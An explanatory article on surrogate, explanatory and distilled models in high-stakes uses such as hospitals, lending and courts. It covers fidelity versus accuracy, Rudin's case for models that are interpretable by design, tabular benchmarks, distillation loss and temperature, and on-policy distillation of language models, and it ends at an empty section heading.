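# How reliable are distilled and surrogate models in high-stakes use?

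## What surrogate and distilled models are

A surrogate model is a model that is simpler or takes less computation to run than another, called the target model, and is fitted to the target model's outputs. The target model might be a neural network with billions of parameters, or a simulation of airflow over a wing that takes days to run. To build the surrogate, an engineer feeds a batch of inputs, called the transfer data, to the target model, records the outputs, and trains the surrogate to reproduce them from the same inputs. The engineer doesn't need to see inside the target model or know the true answers.

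People build surrogates for two purposes. One is to replace a target model that is too slow, too large or too expensive for the job. The other is to explain a target model that stays in use but whose workings nobody can follow. *Tutorial* (Barton, 2020), an introduction for engineers who simulate systems such as queues, lists much the same purposes, which are standing in for further simulation runs and giving insight into how the simulation behaves.

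The effect of a surrogate's error depends on what the surrogate is used for. If a bank replaces its credit model with a surrogate, an error may lead the bank to refuse a loan it should have granted. If the bank keeps the credit model and uses a surrogate only to explain refusals, an error doesn't change the decision, but it gives the applicant a false reason for the refusal. She may then spend a year paying off a credit card that had nothing to do with it.

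### Distilled models, explanatory surrogates and emulators

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give an example from biology of the usual trade-off between size and accuracy. Two teachers, with 650 million and 1.2 billion parameters, predict where a protein sits in a cell with accuracies of 0.81 and 0.80. A student with 8 million parameters reaches 0.75.

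The self-driving company Waymo also uses distilled models on public roads. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its teacher models are too big to run in a vehicle, so smaller students plan the driving on board and a separate validation layer checks the trajectories. Waymo (2026) still described that arrangement in August, by which time its cars had covered 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). That mileage is evidence about the students and the validation layer together. The 2025 post gives no figure for how closely the students match their teachers.

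An explanatory surrogate is a model simple enough to read that explains decisions the target model still makes. Craven and Shavlik describe an example from the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They trained a neural network on a standard set of 303 heart-disease records, then fitted decision trees, which are flow charts of questions, to the network's answers. The trees averaged about 12 questions, few enough for a doctor to read through. This was a laboratory test on real records, and no clinic used the result. Later tools such as LIME fit a small model around one decision at a time.

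An emulator is a surrogate of a physical or engineering simulation, very often a type of statistical model called a Gaussian process. *Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of a textbook on surrogates, gives the example of Uber, which fits surrogates to traffic simulations and uses them to route shared rides in real time. The chapter also mentions epidemics, which researchers simulate among virtual people because they can't release a disease like Ebola in a town to study its spread. When each run takes a lot of computation, they fit an emulator to the few runs they can complete.

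Some models belong to more than one of these families. *When stakes are high* (2020) presents a readable surrogate for insurance pricing that is meant to replace the complex model in production. Across six datasets, it was on average 0.64% less accurate than that model. A surrogate like this looks like an explanation of the complex model, but it works as a replacement when it sets the price.

A domain is high-stakes when one wrong output can deprive someone of life, health, liberty or livelihood, and the harm is hard to undo. Medicine, criminal courts, lending, aviation and severe weather warning fit this definition. Routing shared rides does not, because a bad route only delays people by a few minutes. Surrogates are hard to judge in high-stakes domains because the cases that matter most tend to be rare, and the two kinds of error, such as missing a tornado and raising a false alarm, tend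 to have very different consequences. An average over all cases can hide both how a surrogate does on the rare cases and which kind of error it makes.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target model's outputs. Accuracy is how closely a model's outputs match the truth. Write f(x) for the target model's decision on input x, g(x) for the surrogate's decision, and y for the true answer. Over n test cases, the simplest measures are shares of matches:

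fidelity = (number of cases where g(x) = f(x)) / n

accuracy of the surrogate = (number of cases where g(x) = y) / n

Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease network was right on 84.5% of test cases and its surrogate tree on 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. A standard algorithm that learned a tree directly from the patient records was right on 71.0%. Two models can differ in accuracy by at most the share of cases on which they disagree. Here that limit was 5.9 percentage points, and the actual difference was 2.7. On another of their datasets, about stretches of DNA, the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with its network (85.7%). This can happen because the surrogate is sometimes right when the network is wrong.

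High agreement is also less impressive when both models are accurate. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* that a model with 75% accuracy and a model with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 70% of cases, even if neither was trained on the other. As a control, they propose training a second student by the same procedure from an unrelated teacher, then checking whether the original student agrees with its teacher more than the second student agrees with that same teacher.

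For numerical outputs, such as a predicted cost or a wind speed, the usual measure is R squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − mean of f)²

A value of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the target model exactly. A value of 0 means it does no better than always guessing the target model's average output, and a negative value means it does worse. Replacing f(x) with the true values y makes the formula measure accuracy instead.

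*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compares a linear surrogate's predictions with those of the neural network it imitates, which predicts medical insurance costs, and with the true costs. The surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92, which most people would call faithful. Against the true costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67. An ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data scored 0.78, so anyone who deployed the surrogate because of its high fidelity would have done worse than someone who had never used the network. The surrogate's error against the true costs combines the network's own error with the surrogate's departure from the network, and here the two evidently compounded. This is only one small dataset, but it shows that high fidelity does not guarantee accuracy.

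Whether accuracy or fidelity matters more depends on the purpose. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* argues that accuracy is the key metric when the aim is to replace a network with extracted rules, since the network is then only a means of obtaining them. A surrogate used to explain the target model needs fidelity, because if it corrects the model's mistakes, it misrepresents them. In high-stakes use, a replacement arguably needs fidelity too. If a hospital has run a trial of its target model, the results apply to the surrogate only to the extent that the two models agree.

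The meaning of "fidelity" varies between papers. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) uses "fidelity" and "accuracy" interchangeably for agreement with the target model. Engineers often use "fidelity" to mean closeness to the real physical system. In that sense, *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) takes as an axiom that a surrogate always has less fidelity than the model it approximates. The axiom does not carry over to accuracy in machine learning, where Stanton and colleagues found students that were more accurate than their teachers on test images.

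### A worked example: the hospital risk model

Suppose a hospital has a complex model that scores 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them as high-risk. An analyst fits a decision tree to the model's flags. The tree misses 400 of the 1,000 and flags 100 patients the model did not.

| | Tree flags | Tree does not flag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk model flags | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Risk model does not flag | 100 | 8,900 | 9,000 |
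| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

The tree and the risk model agree on 9,500 of the 10,000 patients, so overall fidelity is 95%. They agree on 600 of the 1,000 patients the risk model flags (60%) and 8,900 of the 9,000 it doesn't (98.9%). Overall fidelity is high mostly because most patients are low-risk. A useless rule that never flags anyone would agree with the risk model on 9,000 patients, for a fidelity of 90%.

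A simple way to catch this is to compute fidelity separately for each class of output, which the German research centre DFKI lists for imbalanced data in its survey of evaluation methods. Poyiadzi and colleagues do the equivalent by reporting a true positive rate and a true negative rate against the target model. For this tree, those rates would be 60% and 98.9%. R² also helps because it includes a comparison with a baseline. If a flag counts as 1 and no flag as 0, the tree gets an R² of about 0.44, and the rule that never flags anyone gets −0.11.

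If the hospital replaces the risk model with the tree, 400 patients whom the model would have flagged get no follow-up. If it keeps the model and uses the tree to explain the model's decisions, those patients still get follow-up, but a doctor who traces one of them through the tree arrives at "low risk", even though the model flagged that patient.

None of this shows how often the tree is right about the patients. If the risk model were right for 90% of them, the tree could be right for anywhere from 85% to 95%, and finding the actual figure would require checking its predictions against the patients' outcomes.

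### Fidelity depends on the inputs

A fidelity figure applies to the particular set of inputs it was measured on. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes empirical fidelity, which is agreement on a finite set of points, from full equivalence, where the surrogate matches the target model on every input in the domain. Nearly all quoted fidelity figures, including those above, measure empirical fidelity, so they provide little information about agreement on inputs unlike those tested.

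Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a surrogate receives in use and those it was trained on. In his tutorial, Barton simulates a queue with mean service times between 0.7 and 0.95 time units and fits a straight line to the average wait. The fitted line is average wait = −44.19 + 61.42 × (service time). As the service time approaches zero, the predicted wait approaches about −44 time units. Even at 0.7, the lowest simulated value, the prediction is slightly below zero.

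Failures in larger models are less obvious. Eshbaugh trained a network and a linear surrogate on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's fidelity to the network was about 0.65 within that range but fell to 0.289 in the poorest tenth. In the richest tenth, fidelity stayed near 0.65, but the network predicted prices badly, and less accurately than the surrogate did. Someone checking only fidelity would not have known that the network's predictions were poor there.

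Gaps in the transfer data do similar damage. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a student to read handwritten digits using transfer data with every 3 removed. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes, for an error rate of about 13% on threes and less than 1% on the other digits. It had still mostly learned to recognise threes, since a single adjustment to its bias towards answering "3" cut the errors on them to 14. But the researchers chose the adjustment using test results and knew which digit was missing, whereas a hospital will not usually know which kind of patient its transfer data left out.

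### Where the methods came from

The oldest branch comes from industrial experiments. Kleijnen (2015), in *Response surface methodology*, dates it to a 1951 article by Box and Wilson on real rather than simulated systems. An engineer who wants the best yield from a chemical process runs a few experiments at different times and temperatures, fits a simple polynomial to the results, changes the settings in the direction the polynomial predicts will raise the yield, and repeats. The fitted polynomial is the response surface. When computer simulations became common, engineers applied the same idea to them. Barton credits Robert Blanning with coining the term "metamodel", meaning a model of a model, in 1974.

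Many simulations always return the same output for the same input, which raised a new statistical problem because ordinary statistics assumes random noise. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) addressed this by treating the output as if it were one draw from a random process. This provides a measure of uncertainty for the surrogate's predictions, and modern emulators still rely on that measure.

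Explanatory surrogates grew out of work on extracting rules from neural networks, which began in the late 1980s and expanded in the 1990s. Many early methods worked only on networks with a special structure or training procedure. Craven and Shavlik's method only required querying the network and recording its outputs, so it would also work on other kinds of opaque model.

Distillation began as a way to save memory and computing time. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, which are collections of models that vote or average, into single small models, with handheld computers and hearing aids among the intended uses. Hinton and colleagues credited that work in 2015 when they introduced the name "distillation" for a related technique, which trains the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, softened to give the small ones more influence. In their digit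 experiment, the large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when trained to match the large one.

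## Deciding whether to approximate a model at all

The hospital with the risk model has three options. It can use the model as it is and accept that nobody can follow its workings. It can train a simple model, such as a short decision tree, directly on patients' records and outcomes. Or it can fit a surrogate to the risk model's outputs. A surrogate tree may look much like a directly trained one, but it learned from the risk model's predictions rather than from what happened to the patients.

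The best-known argument for training the simple model is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues against black boxes, which are models that people can't follow because they are too complicated or because their owners keep them secret.

### Rudin's argument

If an explanatory surrogate agreed with its target model on every input, nobody would need the target, because the readable surrogate could do the same job. If the surrogate agrees on 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the target on the other 10%. Rudin concludes that users who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

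That conclusion goes a little too far, because the target model still makes the decisions, and software can compare the two outputs on each case and withhold the explanation when they differ. In the hospital example, this check would catch all 400 flagged patients whom the tree classifies as low-risk. It would not catch cases where the two models reach the same decision for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. A model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history may never use race. Because race correlates with both, a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions using race, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the model uses race too. The dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, was partly about this problem.

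These points matter much only if a readable model can come close to a black box in accuracy. Rudin argues that it usually can, at least for tabular data, where each column is a meaningful quantity such as age or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and fixing them, which is easier with a readable model. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable model from Rudin's own group performed as well as the black boxes.

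Her explanation is that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. Very different kinds of model often score about the same, which suggests that many models are nearly the best. A large and varied set of such models, which she calls the Rashomon set, probably includes a simple one. This makes an accurate simple model likely but doesn't guarantee one for a given dataset. Her examples come mostly from her own projects, so broader comparisons are a better test.

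### Models that are interpretable by design

A model is interpretable by design when its builder restricts its form so that people can follow its actual calculation. One of Rudin's examples is a list of three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs.

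An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

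Scoring systems are another form of simple model, and doctors have used hand-made ones for decades. An algorithm produced one that estimates the risk of reoffending. It adds one point for people aged 18 to 24, subtracts one for people aged 40 or over, and adds up to three for past arrests. A total of −1 means an estimated risk of 11.9%, and 4 means 95.3%. Short models like these also reduce the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, but only 3% of forms with three entries will.

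Additive models are more flexible. They have the form

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₖ(xₖ)

where each g is a curve for one input. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see how much the predicted risk rises between 60 and 70. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a widely used version that can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

A model that is interpretable by design can still be hard to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the pair terms in EBMs are often so jagged that practitioners can't check them against what they know, and restricts each pair term to a simple bell shape instead. On six datasets, the restricted models were nearly as accurate as additive models with unrestricted pair terms.

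### How much accuracy a simple model gives up

In *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs.

For tabular data, though, the standard choice has long been boosted trees, ensembles in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares them with EBMs using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Across 24 real datasets, the boosted-tree method LightGBM and the EBM nearly tied, averaging 0.9094 and 0.9080. Two more compact interpretable models scored 0.006 to 0.014 below the leaders.

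Those results support Rudin, but competing models have since become stronger. A tabular foundation model is a network trained once on a huge number of tables, often synthetic ones, that then makes predictions on a new table without further training. The benchmark *TabArena* (2025) ranks such models alongside older methods. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports the benchmark's results for 99 entries on 51 datasets, using Elo ratings like those in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on one of these models, a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win on 91% of datasets.

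| Model | Type | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM | Average shortfall from the best entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 1,626 | 91% | 11.7% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1,389 | 73% | 16.9% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1,336 | 66% | 18.1% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,220 | – | 21.2% |
| Linear model | Linear | 949 | 17% | 34.6% |

The last column shows how much lower the best entry's error was on each dataset, on average. The EBM is only slightly behind the boosted trees on this measure, even though it loses to them on most datasets. It is much further behind TabPFN-3, and eleven other entries now rank above TabPFN-3. However, these are percentages of an error that may already be small. If a model has an AUC of 0.90 and error is measured as 1 minus AUC, cutting the error by 21% raises the AUC to about 0.92.

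Averages also hide a lot of variation between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores on seven datasets, using a measure that gives each class equal weight. On one, logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.224, a decision tree 0.448 and XGBoost 0.638. A hospital can't know in advance which kind of dataset it has, and there is no one simple model it should always try. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They found no stable ranking for classification, although EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, led when the task was to predict a number.

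Rudin would fairly object that benchmarks like these use fixed tables, so nobody gets to read the simple model, spot a problem and improve the data. A team can measure the benefit of this process only by trying it. Benchmarks also usually test on data similar to the training data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, instead removed whole regions from the training data of 40 datasets and tested on those regions. Their additive model with pair terms lost less accuracy than LightGBM did. They designed both the model and the test, so this is only modest evidence that smooth additive models handle unfamiliar cases better.

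Rudin's claim holds up fairly well when additive models are compared with boosted trees. It is weaker for linear models, and weaker still when the alternative is a recent foundation model.

### When a surrogate may still be worthwhile

An auditor checking a lender's model doesn't own it, so can't replace it with a rule list. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes the same point about old systems that an organisation still relies on but can't rebuild. Being unable to replace the model is a good reason for the auditor to use a surrogate, provided the lender allows enough queries to fit one. The lender has a much weaker reason to use one, because it chose the model and could have chosen another.

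Rudin's position is harder to defend for images, sound and free text, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin argue in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) that allowing only interpretable models is often a severe limitation. For images, Rudin points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of its photo with parts of training photos, such as a typical sparrow's head. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on. They are only a partial answer, because people can see which parts the network matched, but a deep network still judges how similar those parts are.

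A partial account of a model can also help people find faults. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) point out that scientists learn from idealised models that are strictly false, and that doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons may not match how they reached a judgement. They cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI system added heat maps to its output. Heat maps are not fitted surrogates, so the result may not carry over.

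Rudin concedes part of this. She describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine, and says that even an explanation of a black box would have exposed the problem. That may be optimistic, since Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge research in which explanations failed to reveal this kind of shortcut. An explanatory surrogate is therefore more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for ruling them out.

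The remaining argument for a surrogate is that a teacher can supply labels when true ones are scarce. Suppose a hospital has records for 10,000 patients but knows the outcomes of only 300. Its risk model can score all 10,000, which gives a surrogate tree many more cases to learn from. Craven and Shavlik's surrogate tree for heart disease beat the directly trained tree by about 11 percentage points, though different algorithms built the two trees. The risk model still has to learn from the 300 known outcomes or from data elsewhere, and the tree will copy its mistakes.

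Training the student on true outcomes as well can limit that copying. Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026), in *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, fit a separate linear model for each new case. The fit gives more weight to training cases for which the teacher makes similar predictions, and it includes the teacher's prediction for the new case as an extra data point. With TabPFN as the teacher, this method beat a single directly trained linear model on all 17 datasets and recovered a median of 94% of the teacher's advantage. In a hospital, however, every patient would get a different formula, so a committee would have no single model to approve in advance.

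### When the surrogate does worse than a simple model

Eshbaugh's experiments show how the same idea can go wrong. His 2025 paper, which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces a linearity score for neural networks. The score is the fidelity, measured by R², of the linear model that best fits the network's outputs. A score near 1 means that a linear formula reproduces almost all the variation in those outputs.

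Eshbaugh began with an artificial dataset based on the curve y = x·sin(x) with added noise. The network fitted it almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was −0.01. The curve is symmetrical around zero, so the best straight line through it is flat and has no predictive value. The surrogate and a linear model trained directly on the data both scored about −0.01, so the low linearity score was an accurate sign that a linear surrogate would predict poorly.

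On the medical insurance data, the surrogate did worse than the directly trained linear model despite a linearity score of 0.92. Ordinary regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on the training data, so no linear surrogate can have a smaller error on that data. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, a line fitted to its predictions would, with enough data, match the line fitted to the costs. The surrogate's extra error therefore probably came from mistakes in the network. The surrogate also lost the non-linear patterns that had made the network better than a linear model.

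Eshbaugh writes that surrogates did worse than directly trained linear models in several cases, but his figures show surrogates doing clearly worse only on the insurance dataset. The results table for his third dataset, California house prices, leaves out the directly trained model.

One clear loss is enough to show that fidelity can't settle the choice. That loss, together with the successes of Craven and Shavlik and of Craig and colleagues, suggests treating a directly trained simple model as the baseline to beat. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) similarly advises measuring models at several levels of complexity. Rudin proposes requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Craig and colleagues build the rule into their algorithm, which returns the ordinary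 linear model whenever the teacher is no more accurate.

### Questions for choosing between the options

1. Can the team change the model that makes the decisions? An auditor usually can't, and may have to rely on a surrogate. Its findings are leads to check against the target model itself.
2. How accurate is the best directly trained simple model? The team should try several kinds, test them on true outcomes, and look separately at rare cases and at each type of error. If the complex model's advantage is too small to affect anyone's treatment or loan, the simple model is the better choice.
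3. If the complex model is clearly better, is it really too slow or expensive? In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), the fastest teacher took 187 milliseconds and a distilled tree about 7. That difference matters little during a hospital appointment, so the hospital could just use the teacher.
4. If the complex model is too slow or expensive, does a surrogate beat the simple model on true outcomes? If not, the team has no reason to use it as a replacement, however high its fidelity.
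5. Does anyone need the actual reason for a decision? A surrogate can't guarantee one. A patient or loan applicant who is entitled to the real reason needs a model that is interpretable by design, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

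## Distilling a large model into a smaller one

Suppose the hospital's complex model is clearly better than any simple one, but too slow or expensive for everyday use. Distillation trains a cheaper model, called the student, to copy the complex one, called the teacher. The student is usually a smaller neural network, so doctors can't read it as they could a short decision tree. Its value depends on how closely it reproduces the teacher's outputs and on which cases it gets wrong.

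### The procedure

The team first chooses the transfer data, which can be the teacher's training data or new, unlabelled inputs. Hinton and colleagues found that reusing the training data worked well. Stanton and colleagues later compared the options by splitting a set of photos in half and training a teacher on one half. A student trained on the same half was more accurate than one trained on the other half, but it agreed with the teacher less often. A student trained on both halves combined the two advantages. A hospital would therefore want to use recent patients' data as well as the old records, with enough rare cases among them, given the results for the student that never saw a 3.

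Before running the teacher on these inputs, the team should check that it suits the task. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that language-model students could do up to 40% worse if the teacher hadn't first been trained on that kind of task. Fang and colleagues add that a teacher's calibration, or how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right, often matters more than its accuracy. This makes sense because the student usually learns from those confidences.

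The team also has to choose which signal the student will match:

- Final answers carry the least information, but a commercial provider may release nothing else.
- Probabilities show how likely the teacher rates every possible answer, and are the usual choice for classifiers.
- Internal features are the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. Matching them requires full access to the teacher and some way to line up layers of different sizes.
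- Written reasoning is the text a language model produces before its answer, and the student can learn to produce similar text.

Then the team trains the student. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the student's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce the loss. The loss measures how far those outputs are from their targets.

Finally, the team tests the student on cases that neither model has seen. Many teams only check whether the student has kept most of the teacher's test score. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score shouldn't be the default evidence of success, because distillation always loses something and the score may not show whether the intended use depends on what was lost.

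### The loss and the temperature

A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Suppose a teacher scores a chest X-ray 5 for pneumonia, 2 for heart failure and 0 for healthy, while a half-trained student scores it 3, 2 and 1.

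| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Healthy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher, T = 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Teacher, T = 4 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Student, T = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Student, T = 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The usual loss has two parts:

loss = α × (−ln s) + (1 − α) × T² × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here, s is the student's probability for the true class at temperature 1, and p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the higher temperature. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two match exactly. The weight α sets how much the true label counts.

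If the patient has pneumonia, the label part of the loss is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41. The KL divergence at temperature 4 is about 0.048, and multiplying by T² = 16 gives 0.77. With α = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 × 0.41 + 0.8 × 0.77, or about 0.70. Training then adjusts the student's scores to reduce the average loss over many patients.

The teacher's term is multiplied by T² because raising the temperature weakens the teacher's influence on each adjustment by about that factor. The multiplication restores the balance, so a team can try different temperatures without resetting α. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher's probabilities.

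The best temperature depends on the student. In their digit experiment, any temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each layer, but students with only 30 did best between 2.5 and 4. At very high temperatures, training pushes the student to match all of the teacher's raw scores, including the very low ones, and a tiny student may not have the capacity. Small language models seem to be even more sensitive. Ramesh and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 2. At 5, the accuracy of one student with 0.5 billion parameters fell to 8.3% on maths problems.

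### What the softer targets teach

The label for an image of a 2 gives only the correct digit, while the teacher's probabilities also show which other digits the image resembles. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a teacher might give one handwritten 2 a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and reverse those probabilities for another 2. Numbers that small have almost no effect on training at temperature 1. At temperature 4, they rise to roughly 0.03 and 0.006 of the top class's probability, so the student can learn which 2s look like 3s. In the X-ray example, the student learns that this pneumonia looks more like heart failure than like a healthy chest.

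In a speech recognition test from the same paper, a single network correctly identified 58.9% of short slices of sound, and averaging ten such networks raised this to 61.1%. A student network the size of one of them reached 60.8% after learning from the ten, so it kept more than 80% of the improvement from averaging.

Some researchers suspected that softer targets help only because they discourage overconfidence. If so, label smoothing, which takes a little probability from the true class and spreads it evenly over the others, should work just as well. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* using CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photos in 100 classes. They trained the teacher on the full training set and the students on all or part of it.

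| Student's share of the data | Accuracy with labels alone | Gain from label smoothing | Gain from distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 12.4% | +0.5 | +9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | +0.4 | +25.5 |
| 40% | 65.7% | +0.6 | +8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | +0.5 | +2.1 |

Label smoothing can't account for gains of that size. The gains also shrank when the students were trained on only the teacher's top answer, so the probabilities of the other classes seem to matter.

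This is encouraging for a hospital that has few records of its own but has a teacher trained on many more from elsewhere. However, a teacher can also limit how well a student performs. In another of their experiments, distillation beat training on labels for five of six photo collections. The exception was the largest, with 75,750 photos of food, where the distilled student scored 75.1%, the label-trained one 81.8%, and the teacher 70.8%. Distillation also doesn't always save computing during training, because the teacher has to run as well. In two of three language-model comparisons, it was less efficient than training on ordinary text.

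### Distilling a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so an engineer can apply the loss above token by token. A simpler method is to have the teacher write answers and train the student to reproduce them. The loss is −ln of the probability that the student gives to the teacher's text. This method needs only the text, so it works even when the teacher's owner keeps the probabilities private.

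Training on the teacher's text has a weakness called exposure bias. The student always continues the teacher's text during training but continues its own text in use. After an early mistake, it may be continuing a passage unlike anything in its training data.

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write and the teacher grade. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher then computes how likely it would have been to choose each token that the student chose. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for training language models, gives the signal for each token as

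ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)

Suppose the student is writing a discharge note and chooses "daily", giving it a probability of 0.6 when the teacher gives it 0.1. The signal is the log of the ratio between them, ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, and training makes "daily" less likely in that position. If the student's probability is 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.8, the signal is about −1.4, and training makes the token more likely. The teacher and student must divide text into the same tokens. The team also needs the teacher's probabilities, which rules out some commercial models as teachers.

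Averaged over many samples, this signal is a KL divergence with the two models' roles swapped, known as the reverse KL. According to Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, the ordinary direction pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, and a student without the capacity for that can spread its probabilities too broadly and make things up. The reverse direction penalises text that is unlikely under the teacher, so the student concentrates on the teacher's most likely answers. *A Brief Overview* (2026) notes that this makes students sharper and more deterministic, which may be a drawback in medicine. If a teacher is split 60–40 between two diagnoses, a student trained this way may give the first one nearly every time, with a confidence that hides the teacher's uncertainty.

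On-policy distillation has produced good enough results to become common. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), which introduced a general version of the method, found that it worked better than training on fixed text when the teacher and student were the same size and the task was school maths problems. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of computing time. Qwen's developers started with a student of 8 billion parameters that had already learned from teachers' text and scored 55.0% on a set of competition maths problems. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

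Ye and colleagues tested the method on medical exam questions. The teacher model had carefully written instructions in its prompt, and the student had to learn to answer equally well without them. A student with 3 billion parameters scored 71.0% after training on the teacher's text and 76.3% after on-policy distillation. A student with 8 billion parameters scored 75.2% and 76.7%. The test had only 500 questions, so the larger student's 1.5-point difference could easily be chance.

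On-policy distillation can also fail in ways that are hard to predict. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained the same small student with two teachers. With one, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and the teacher, but with the other, which was larger and scored slightly higher, it didn't improve at all. In another test, a student that had improved through reinforcement learning fell back to its earlier level after distillation from a model that outscored it. A team therefore can't choose a teacher by its benchmark score.

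Li and colleagues trace the difference to how similarly the two models write. The overlap between the student's and the teacher's likeliest next tokens rose from 72% to 91% in successful runs but barely changed in failed ones. Training the student on the teacher's text before on-policy distillation raised the initial overlap and led to better final results. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two-phase method for a later set of Qwen models.

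Distillation is harder when answers are long. Li and colleagues cut off students' long solutions at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. By then the teacher was continuing text very different from its own, so its grades for late tokens are probably less reliable too. Training also became unstable when answers could run to 10,000 tokens or more. A team distilling a model for long case reviews should check the later parts of the output separately.

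### Accurate students that disagree with their teachers

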